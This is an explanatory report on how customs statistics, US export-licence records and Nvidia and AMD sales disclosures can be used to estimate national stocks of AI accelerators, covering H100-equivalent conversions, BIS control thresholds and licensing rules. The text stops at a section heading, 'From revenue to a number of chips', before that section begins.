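# Customs statistics and export-licence records as evidence of national AI accelerator stocks

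## What a national stock is and which records a chip leaves behind

A country's stock of AI accelerators is the number of specialised AI processors on its territory at a given date. No government publishes this number. Outsiders estimate it by combining chipmakers' accounts, US export licences, customs statistics, court files and surveys of data centres. Companies and officials keep these records for other purposes, and each record covers one point in a chip's history.

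Export controls create most of the demand for estimates of national chip stocks. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and officials can hardly judge whether the restrictions work without knowing roughly how many chips China has despite them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that without a credible figure the policy rests on guesswork. Licensing creates a narrower need for the same kind of figure. Under a rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues US export licences, approval depends partly on whether a sale to China would take chips away from American customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the rule gives no method for determining this.

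Economists also want the figure, but they have no official series. When staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) compared countries' computing power, they used data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, and labelled the Chinese figures lower bounds. Drafters of international agreements would need a more defensible figure than any of these users, because if a treaty set quotas or votes by computing power, every party would have a motive to dispute the count.

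### Counting unlike chips

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train AI models and run them for users (inference). Nvidia's accelerators are GPUs, which developed from graphics chips and can do many kinds of parallel calculation, while Google's TPUs are custom chips for a narrower set of operations. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, about half of them Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Such counts usually exclude gaming cards, although some AI developers use them.

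The size of a national stock depends on what is counted as one chip. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell-generation GPUs outside China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats that as three million, because Huang was counting dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, and each Blackwell GPU contains two.

A plain count also hides how far accelerators differ in power. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The rule in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. (Eight bits is the size of the numbers in the calculation, and AI companies now commonly work at that precision.)

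Nvidia's H20, a chip that the company weakened to fit US export rules, shows what the conversion does. ChinaTalk puts Chinese purchases of it at 1,495,352 up to April 2025. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic, and at half that without it. Epoch AI's rule uses the figure without the shortcut, 1,979 trillion. The H20's comparable rating is about 296 trillion, so:

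296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15 H100e per chip

1,495,352 chips × 0.1496 ≈ 224,000 H100e

An analyst who mistakenly used the H100's larger figure would halve the answer. The choice of unit matters just as much. By ChinaTalk's numbers, H20s make up about three quarters of the accelerators that China bought legally from Nvidia and AMD, but a little under half of their total computing power. Converting to H100 equivalents (H100e) can also raise a total, as a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100e.

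The H100e conversion relies on rated specifications rather than measured performance, and it leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software. It counts Nvidia's H20 as less than a sixth of an H100, but the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. The conversion may overstate Huawei's Ascend chips, since outsiders have seen little independent testing of whether they reach their ratings. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world capacity for agentic inference, the running of models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which rated 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with equal H100e totals could therefore differ a good deal in what they can do with their chips. H100e is still used because it needs only a datasheet and a chip count, while a better unit would need test results for every chip.

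### Three meanings of "national"

Suppose that Oracle, an American company, owns accelerators in Johor, Malaysia, and rents them to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. These chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership, and Chinese by use. A real ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power that Chinese companies access abroad.

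Published figures for "China" differ partly because they measure different things. ChinaTalk's headline total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.0 million of that is capacity in other countries that Chinese customers can use remotely. Excluding it leaves roughly 1.8 million in China, a drop of more than a third due entirely to the change in definition.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, wherever they are located. Accelerators that OpenAI rents from Microsoft therefore count as Microsoft's. The "China" category covers companies based in the People's Republic and excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's companion count, *AI Chip Users*, covers the computing power available to the largest AI developers, whoever owns it.

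"National stock" means the accelerators physically in a country, unless ownership or use is specified, because customs records show goods crossing a border but not who later logs in to them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogues individual large systems, places about three quarters of their performance in the United States and 15% in China, and warns that a system's location does not determine who uses it. According to Epoch AI's newer database, built on customs records and domestic production, 72% of the computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Both sets of shares are by location, but the first covers known large systems, while the second tries to cover everything.

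Nvidia's accounts combine Hong Kong and mainland China, but United Nations trade data treat them as separate customs areas, as AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out. A chip that goes from one to the other therefore counts as an export in the UN data. An analyst who adds up imports for both places without removing the trade between them will count some chips twice.

### The stock as an account

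With the territory fixed, the stock obeys a simple identity:

**stock at year end = stock at year start + domestic production kept at home + imports − exports and re-exports − retirements + error**

Domestic production kept at home means accelerators that a country's factories finish and that stay in the country. The export term covers only chips already counted in the stock. Otherwise the calculation for Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all the world's leading accelerators, would subtract chips that were never added and give a stock far below zero. Re-exports are foreign goods that a country imports and then sends abroad without substantially changing them. Retirements are chips that have failed or been scrapped.

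The error term consists of unrecorded flows, and for China it is large. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The same chips cause the opposite error elsewhere. If a thousand accelerators enter Malaysia with a proper declaration and leave for China without one, Malaysia's recorded stock is a thousand too high and China's is a thousand too low.

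Each year's count starts from the previous year's closing figure, so a missed shipment distorts the total until those chips go out of use. Errors in the initial figure matter less. Epoch AI starts its Nvidia count in 2022 and omits earlier chips, arguing that sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments would dominate the total even if no chip ever wore out.

Analysts can also use the identity to check national estimates against global shipments. When it is summed over every country, imports and exports cancel, apart from goods in transit, leaving world production minus retirements. If the national estimates add up to more accelerators than the designers have shipped, at least one estimate is too high. The check is weak for any single country, because a large overestimate for one can offset a large underestimate for another.

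A chip can belong to the stock without doing any work. It may sit in a warehouse until its data centre has power or a finished building. Hence a second line:

**installed capacity = stock − accelerators delivered but not yet able to run**

### One GPU and its paper trail

A B200, a Blackwell GPU, passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no factory for it, so TSMC prints the circuits onto a silicon wafer in Taiwan, in hundreds of steps. Packaging plants then cut the wafer into dies, test them, and mount the good ones next to stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Nvidia's *Business*, the opening part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test the final products. Most B200s are built into racks of 72 GPUs, together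 with ordinary processors, cables and cooling. The assembled machine is then shipped to the Gulf.

The main records along the way are these, if the final assembly also takes place in Taiwan:

| Event | Record | Who holds it | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and its partners make and package the GPU | Production records | TSMC, the packaging firms, Nvidia | Company totals, analysts' estimates |
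| Nvidia delivers the GPU to a server maker | Sale | Nvidia and the buyer | Quarterly revenue |
| The US government permits the shipment | Export licence | BIS and the applicant | Scattered totals and company statements |
| The rack leaves Taiwan | Export declaration | Taiwanese customs | Monthly totals by type of goods and destination |
| The rack enters the Emirates | Import declaration | Emirati customs | Totals by type of goods and origin |
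| The operator installs the rack | Site inventory | The data centre's operator | Announcements, satellite images, power figures |

The United States issues the licence even if the rack never enters the country, because rules it announced in October 2023 require one for chips of this class going to the Emirates. The licence row would not apply to a data centre in the United States.

No published source links these records or traces a serial number from sale to import declaration, so analysts match totals, which come in different units. Nvidia reports sales in dollars, which analysts convert to chip counts using estimated prices. Customs authorities report values and quantities under HS codes, the shared international classification of goods, but no code is specific to AI accelerators. A rack of 72 GPUs may appear as a single computer.

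That last problem is much older than AI. AEI estimates that the United States takes in around 15% of the world's chip production on net, yet the country reports only $40 billion of chip imports, about 3% of the world's. The gap arises because customs statistics record chips that arrive inside phones, cars and servers under those products.

The records can also put the same GPU in different countries. Nvidia reports sales by the country of the customer's headquarters, and the *Segment Information* note in its accounts states that the end customer and the shipping destination may be elsewhere. If an American cloud company ordered the Emirati machines, Nvidia could record the sale as American even though the import declaration was filed in the UAE. The dates can differ too, because Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often the server maker, and the chip may not be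 in use until weeks or months later.

Two countries' records of the same trade can disagree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

Some routes create trade records in a country where the chips do not stay. In February 2026 the US government licensed small sales of Nvidia's H200 to particular customers in China, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States. Any chips sent this way would be recorded as American imports, incur a 25% tariff, and then be recorded as exports when they left. Anyone who counted only the imports would wrongly add them to the American stock. Nvidia had earned nothing under the licence when it filed its report.

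A Huawei accelerator made and installed in China leaves far fewer records. It needs no US export licence and crosses no border on its way to the data centre, so the only evidence is company disclosures and analysts' estimates of production. ChinaTalk attributes about 904,000 H100e to Chinese designers, roughly half of the total it estimates is on Chinese territory. Customs and licence records would miss that half even if they were complete.

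## What US export-licence records show

American-designed accelerators fall under US licensing even when a Taiwanese factory makes the chip and a Taiwanese contractor builds the server. But a licence is only permission to ship, and BIS requires one only for certain chips, destinations and customers, so other shipments don't appear in licence records.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

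The foreign direct product rule extends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for civilian goods with military uses, to some products made abroad. A product qualifies if it results directly from listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment results directly from such technology or software. TSMC relies on American chip-making machines, so its advanced chips meet this test. The version of the rule for advanced computing also requires the product to match one of the control entries for accelerators or for the computers that contain them.

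A chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. For example, an H100 made in Taiwan and sold to a German company in Germany is subject to the EAR, but the seller normally doesn't need a licence. In November 2026, BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier attempt at worldwide licensing, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

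Differences in terminology can mislead anyone who compares licences with trade data. Under the EAR, a shipment of Taiwanese-made accelerators from Taiwan to Malaysia is a "reexport" or an "export from abroad", but Taiwanese customs would record it as an ordinary export because the goods were made there.

### Which chips the entries cover

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered entries. Entry 3A090 covers chips, and 4A090 covers computers, boards and components that contain them. In October 2023, BIS rewrote 3A090 with two simpler paragraphs, .a and .b (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The same rule added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries for products that contain a covered chip but belong in those entries for a different reason, such as a server controlled for its encryption. A search of licences for 3A090 alone would therefore miss some accelerators.

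The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the operation in bits**

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its total processing performance (TPP) is the highest result. At 8 bits, the H100's rating without sparsity gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's dies in square millimetres, counting only dies made with advanced transistors. This measure stops designers from avoiding the control by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones.

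The thresholds are:

- **3A090.a:** TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b:** TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below these thresholds. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, slightly under 2,400, and its die of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, slightly under 3.2. The US government nevertheless told Nvidia in April 2025 that H20 sales to China needed a licence. BIS can require a licence by letter to a single company, so the published entries do not list every chip that needs one.

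Dividing an accelerator's TPP by 15,832 gives its H100e, and the table shows this conversion for five accelerators. The last column refers to a January 2026 policy under which BIS considers some sales to China case by case.

| Chip | TPP | H100e | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4,000 | Below 3A090; licence required by letter |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 0.32 | about 2,000 | In 3A090.a; within the January limits |
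| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 4,800 | In 3A090.a; within the January limits |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 1.32 | 6,000 | In 3A090.a; just within the January limits |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 2.27 | 8,000 | In 3A090.a; above the January limits |

The legal category differs from the one analysts count. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285 and so meets 3A090.a, but most accelerator counts leave out gaming cards.

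Chip factories face a different test because they may not know what a customer's design can do. They must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved the designer. From April 13, 2026, designers who had qualified automatically had to apply for approval, according to a summary of the rules, *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. In November BIS narrowed the remaining ways to rebut the presumption. The system can therefore cover a Chinese-designed accelerator made by a foundry outside China, but not one made entirely in China.

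### Which shipments need a licence

The destination rules in force in December 2026 date from November 19, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It also restores the older requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in the Export Administration Regulations, according to Morrison Foerster. China is in D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, and the Gulf states are in D:4.

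BIS guidance described in *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* requires a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, even when the chips go elsewhere. By contrast, sales to American companies in the five newly listed countries need no licence if the exporter reports the shipments.

The November rule also covers some chips based on who will use them. Sellers need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to such a company's subsidiary. That is about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. The threshold applies to the total capacity across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among them.

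Some examples for H100s shipped from Taiwan:

| Destination and buyer | US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Germany, a German company with no large Chinese customers | No |
| Germany, a subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates, an Emirati company | Yes |
| Malaysia, a Malaysian company | Yes |
| Malaysia, an American cloud company with no large Chinese customers | No, if the exporter reports the shipment |
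| Japan, a data centre that will give a Chinese company 1,000 H100s to train models | Yes |
| United States, an American company | No |

These rules are too new to explain the chips already in place. Until November 2026, a Malaysian company could usually buy accelerators without a US licence, and it could rent them to a Chinese customer without one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the freedom to rent to a January 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export.

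The new data-centre licences could eventually help show how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad, which customs data cannot. Existing data centres above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence to keep serving these companies. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that operators need no licence for computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products a user sees, although they must report this use. A company like ByteDance could do a lot of this work, so a total based on licences alone would be too low.

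### What a licence contains

Exporters apply through an online system called SNAP-R. The Bureau of Industry and Security also keeps a paper version, form 748-P, with separate appendices for items and end users. An application gives:

- the control entry, model, manufacturer and technical description of each item;
- the quantity, unit price and total value;
- the purchaser, any intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee and the end user;
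- the intended use.

The consignee and the end user may differ. A server company in Singapore might receive the machines while a bank in another country uses them. The end user's location matters more for estimating a national stock, so a list of licences by consignee could put the chips in the wrong country. The regulations in force in August 2026 also required applications for the most powerful accelerators to include purchase orders, which would tie a request to an actual sale.

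An approved licence carries over the details in the application as limits. It also has a number, an expiry date (usually four years after issue) and often conditions about security or resale. The quantity may refer to servers rather than chips. If a licence covers 1,000 servers, the reader needs the technical description to know whether that means 1,000 accelerators or 8,000.

If the goods leave from the United States, the exporter must also file Electronic Export Information, a declaration in a government database called the Automated Export System. The declaration gives the shipment's date, port, destination, customs classification, quantity and value, as well as the licence number. Officials can add up the filings under a licence number to see how much of the licence the exporter has used.

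US export filings are a poor guide to how many licensed accelerators were shipped, because many accelerators never enter the United States. A rack shipped from Taiwan to the United Arab Emirates can require a BIS licence but generates no US export filing. BIS learns what was shipped only if it made reporting a condition of the licence or asks the company afterwards.

### Why approved value is not shipped value

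A company may hold a licence and ship nothing because the customer cancels, the foreign government objects, or a newer chip makes the old order unattractive. Exporters also have reason to request more than they expect to sell, since a second application takes time. The same chip may also appear in two licences, first when it goes to a server maker and again when the finished server goes to its user.

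Licence data on Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC give some sense of the possible error in treating licence values as exports. Figures published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in October 2021 show that BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's between November 2020 and April 2021. The total was $103 billion in less than six months, while all US goods exports to China in 2020 came to about $125 billion. According to Commerce Department data reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2022, less than half a percent of those 2020 exports, or roughly $0.6 billion at most, were made under licence.

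Treating the $103 billion in approvals as deliveries would have greatly overstated shipments. But $0.6 billion divided by $103 billion is not a usage rate, because the periods differ, the licences could run for years, and many of them probably covered foreign-made goods that US export statistics leave out. BIS publishes no regular series comparing approved with shipped value for AI accelerators, so analysts have no discount to apply to a licence total.

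### Who may see the records

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to withhold licence applications, decisions and related information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that disclosure is in the national interest. It also exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. Declarations in the Automated Export System are confidential under a separate rule in the law that governs the Census Bureau.

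Congress has better access because the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request licence information. The committee can publish material that companies submitted in confidence only if the full committee decides that withholding it would harm the national interest. A committee vote made the Huawei and SMIC figures public, but such releases are rare, and those figures did not separate AI chips from other goods.

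The data BIS routinely publishes are much coarser. Its annual reports and country summaries give the numbers of applications, approvals, denials and returns, along with total values and processing times. A yearly total for China combines accelerators with machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts, so it cannot yield a chip count.

The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, signed in August 2025, requires BIS to report to Congress every year on licence applications. The reports must name the applicant and the end user, describe the item, estimate its value and give the decision. They must also cover end-use checks, in which officials check whether goods are where the exporter said they would be. The first report was due in August 2026.

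The law covers only customers that are on either of two US restriction lists, the Entity List or the Military End-User List, and that are located or do business in an arms-embargoed country. A Chinese internet company on neither list is not covered, however many accelerators it buys. The public may see aggregate statistics, but the entries on individual applications remain confidential. Even members of Congress would not get a national total from these reports, because a decision on an application does not establish that anything arrived.

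Most public information on AI-chip licences therefore comes from announcements about particular deals. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that licences issued that September allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s (about 19,000 H100e) to the Emirates. It gave the total in A100s, although the machines would use Nvidia's much newer GB300. Later that month the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

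The figure of 35,000 in the second announcement might mean 35,000 GPUs or 70,000, because "GB300" can refer to a module with two GPUs and one ordinary processor. The licence file presumably specifies which. Both announcements also set maximums, so an estimate of the stock in the Gulf should count the chips only when there is evidence of delivery.

### The H200 as a test case

Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic rating as the H100 but more and faster memory. Until late 2025, BIS reviewed applications to export it to China under a presumption of denial. On December 8, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee.

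The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into the regulations on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States that had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

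The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from Taiwan or another third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. A Taiwanese-made H200 therefore has to go through the United States first, which adds a laboratory certificate and an American export declaration to its records.

The volume condition limits the total processing performance exported to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The comparison covers the same product, from its first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. If Nvidia had sold 800,000 H200s for American use, the ceiling would be 400,000 chips, equal to 400,000 H100e. This legal maximum would be weak evidence of how many chips China bought.

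To show that it meets the condition, the applicant must tell BIS how many units of the product it has shipped for use in the United States. Licence records normally lack a count of domestic deliveries, because those sales need no licence, but the H200 file contains one. BIS gets this count only for models that someone wants to sell to China. It gets no such count for the B200 this way, because the B200 exceeds the performance limits.

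The cap may be hard to check if several companies export the same chip. Nvidia knows how many H200s it has sold but may not know where every server maker sent them, and each server maker knows only its own shipments. Each applicant must supply evidence about the aggregate, but the rule includes no method for combining their figures. BIS could combine them from the applications it holds.

The testing condition requires a laboratory headquartered in the United States to confirm the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds before each shipment leaves. The laboratory must do the work on American territory and have no financial stake in the parties to the sale. It can test a representative sample, which it must choose itself. The resulting certificate is good evidence that a batch contains H200s rather than something faster, but weaker evidence of quantity, because nobody has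 to test or count every chip.

Applicants must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list any intended remote users from China and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. An H200 licence file should therefore show where the chips are and who some of their users are, which is more than most records in this field show.

The public has seen very little of the US export-licence records. In May 2026, three months after the first small licences, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s. That report is useful evidence of policy and demand, but it does not alone justify changing an estimate of China's stock. An analyst also needs delivery data, from Nvidia's accounts or from customs, and has to avoid counting the same chips both as approved and as imported.

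### Chips that leave no licence record

US export-licence records cover almost none of the largest national stock, that of the United States. Nvidia needs no export licence to sell to an American server maker, which needs none to sell to a data centre in Texas. If the server comes from Taiwan or Mexico, the United States has an import record, but BIS has no licence record.

US export-licence records also omit sales to most companies in Japan, Britain and Germany, as well as smuggled chips and China's own chips. Coverage is best for destinations where the US government is most worried about diversion, so the records are useful for studying a restricted route but poor for comparing countries. Licence totals would put the United Arab Emirates far ahead of Germany even if Germany had more chips.

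Rule changes can have the same effect within one country. There will be many more licences for exports to Malaysia in 2027 than in 2025, whether or not its imports grow, but the exemption for American companies will keep some of the largest data centres there out of the licence count. Monthly reporting under that exemption starts in December 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026). If the reports give quantities, BIS could combine them with its licence records to track new deliveries to the five countries fairly closely. Outsiders could do so only if the agency published totals.

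It can be unclear which past exports needed a licence, as a dispute over Chinese subsidiaries shows. The licence requirement based on the location of a buyer's headquarters dates from November 2023. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to another part of the regulations, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that licences were necessary. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licences for about 18 months, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether any such gap had existed. If companies acted as though no licence was needed, the absence of licences from that period is not evidence that Chinese subsidiaries abroad bought no chips.

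### The AI Diffusion Rule's country allocations

The United States came closest to using licences to record national accelerator stocks in January 2025, under the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) would have required licences for advanced accelerators worldwide. It exempted many sales to 18 close allies and kept the presumption of denial for China and other embargoed countries. It set limits on computing power for the more than 120 countries in between.

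Each of those countries received a basic allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100e at 15,832 TPP each. BIS would have subtracted each approved licence from the allocation and refused further applications once none was left. Counting in TPP had the advantage that newer, faster chips would have used up the allocation sooner, and nobody would have had to decide whether a two-die GPU was one chip or two.

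Several channels bypassed the country's balance:

- **Small orders.** A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100e, without drawing on the allocation. Ten buyers at this limit would have added 17,000 H100e in a year, a third of the country's three-year allocation.
- **National authorisations.** An approved company could build up to 5.064 billion TPP, or about 320,000 H100e, in one country by the end of 2027.
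- **Universal authorisations.** Approved companies from the United States and the 18 allies could build in many countries without separate licences. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and those allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country.

A country's true total could therefore have been several times its basic allocation. To calculate it, an official would have had to add the chips in small orders and in authorised companies' data centres to those covered by licences. The 75% and 7% limits would have helped, because a company would have needed an inventory of its chips by country, including those in the United States, to prove that it met them.

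The ledger also excluded accelerators already in each country and counted only sales from 2025 onward, so it would have measured permitted additions rather than a stock. It did not subtract retired chips, and an unused licence would have reduced the remaining allocation just as a delivery would. Allied countries had no allocation to draw down.

BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and removed the provisions from the regulations in November 2026. Under the remaining licensing system, BIS decides whether individual sales may go ahead but does not have to keep a running total for any country.

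## What chipmakers' sales disclosures reveal

Chipmakers' accounts record actual sales, not just the shipments that export licences allow. Nvidia and AMD must report their results to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter, and outside auditors examine the annual accounts. Their revenue is therefore some of the strongest evidence of how many accelerators exist. It is weak evidence of which country the chips are in, because both companies report revenue and customers, not the number of chips sold or where they are located.

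### What Nvidia and AMD report

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data-centre products. About $60.1 billion of that $107.6 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the filing. The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter, although some Chinese firms had clearance to buy H200s.

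AMD's accounts are harder to use because its data-centre segment combines Instinct accelerators with EPYC, its ordinary server processors. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) had to separate the two using occasional remarks by the company, mainly that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. The whole segment brought in $12.6 billion that year. For the second quarter of 2025, the paper estimates Instinct's share of segment revenue at between 25% and 40%, or $0.8–1.3 billion. The high estimate is about 60% above the low one, and converting revenue into chip counts adds further uncertainty because it requires assuming a price per chip.

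US accounting rules require companies to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of revenue, but not to name that customer. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that one direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue and another for 14% in fiscal 2026, which ended on January 25, 2026. A direct customer is whoever buys from Nvidia, often a server maker that will pass the chips on, so Epoch AI considers these percentages of little help in working out who ends up with the hardware. Nvidia also estimates its indirect customers' purchases from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data.

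Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Sales totals exclude these goods, even though they are already in some country. It is hard to estimate how many chips they represent because accountants value inventory at cost. At a gross margin of 75%, a GPU that sells for $30,000 would be recorded at about $7,500, so dividing the inventory by the sale price would give too few chips. Inventory also includes parts and unfinished products, and counting these as finished chips would have the opposite effect.

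Export controls show up in chipmakers' accounts as write-downs. After the US government required licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use. AMD took an $800 million charge over the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market. Such charges are evidence of chips that had not reached China, but the companies may still sell them later. AMD later disclosed $390 million of MI308X sales to China in 2025, or about 32,500 chips at the $12,000 price that Epoch AI uses.

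### Billing address, headquarters and Singapore

Nvidia used to assign each sale to the country of the customer's billing address. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on October 26, 2025, it switched to the country of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years. Fiscal 2025 therefore has two geographic breakdowns, one from that year's annual report and one from *Segment Information* in the next:

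| Revenue, $ billion | Fiscal 2025, by billing address | Fiscal 2025, by headquarters | Fiscal 2026, by headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | 149.6 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | not listed | not listed |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | 42.3 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 215.9 |

Singapore provided 18% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025 by billing address, more than any country except the United States. Nvidia explained in the same annual report that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that the products almost always went elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue, or under $2.6 billion. At $30,000 per GPU, an analyst who mistook invoices for deliveries would place about 790,000 GPUs in Singapore, while the shipment figure allows for fewer than 87,000. (Both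 numbers are too high, since some of the money bought other products.)

Secondary sources make it easy to mistake Nvidia's old basis for assigning sales to countries. The Energy Mag describes it as shipping destination, which would put all $23.7 billion of goods in Singapore. *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, an AFP report carried in Hürriyet Daily News, correctly gives it as billing address.

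The switch removed Singapore from the breakdown at a time of concern about the diversion of chips to China. American authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China. In November 2026, US newspapers reported that the SEC had opened an early-stage inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. It is unclear whether the inquiry concerns the change in geographic reporting, and it may end without charges.

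Classifying revenue by customers' headquarters also has problems. Switching to it raised Nvidia's reported China revenue for fiscal 2025 from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, although no chips had moved, presumably because Chinese companies had been paying through offices elsewhere. H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and, according to commentary by Nvidia's finance chief reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, insignificant by the third. Yet customers with Chinese headquarters spent $19.7 billion over the year. The rest could include gaming cards, networking equipment, and accelerators for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, which the geographic table does not separate. Dividing $19.7 billion by the price of an H20 would give about 1.6 million chips, but the $4.6 billion bought only around 400,000.

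Taiwan's $42.3 billion mostly reflects the server industry. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese companies came from end customers in the United States and Europe. This helps rule out a huge Taiwanese stock, but it does not show how the chips were divided between the two regions, and an American end customer may install them in a third region.

### From revenue to a number of chips

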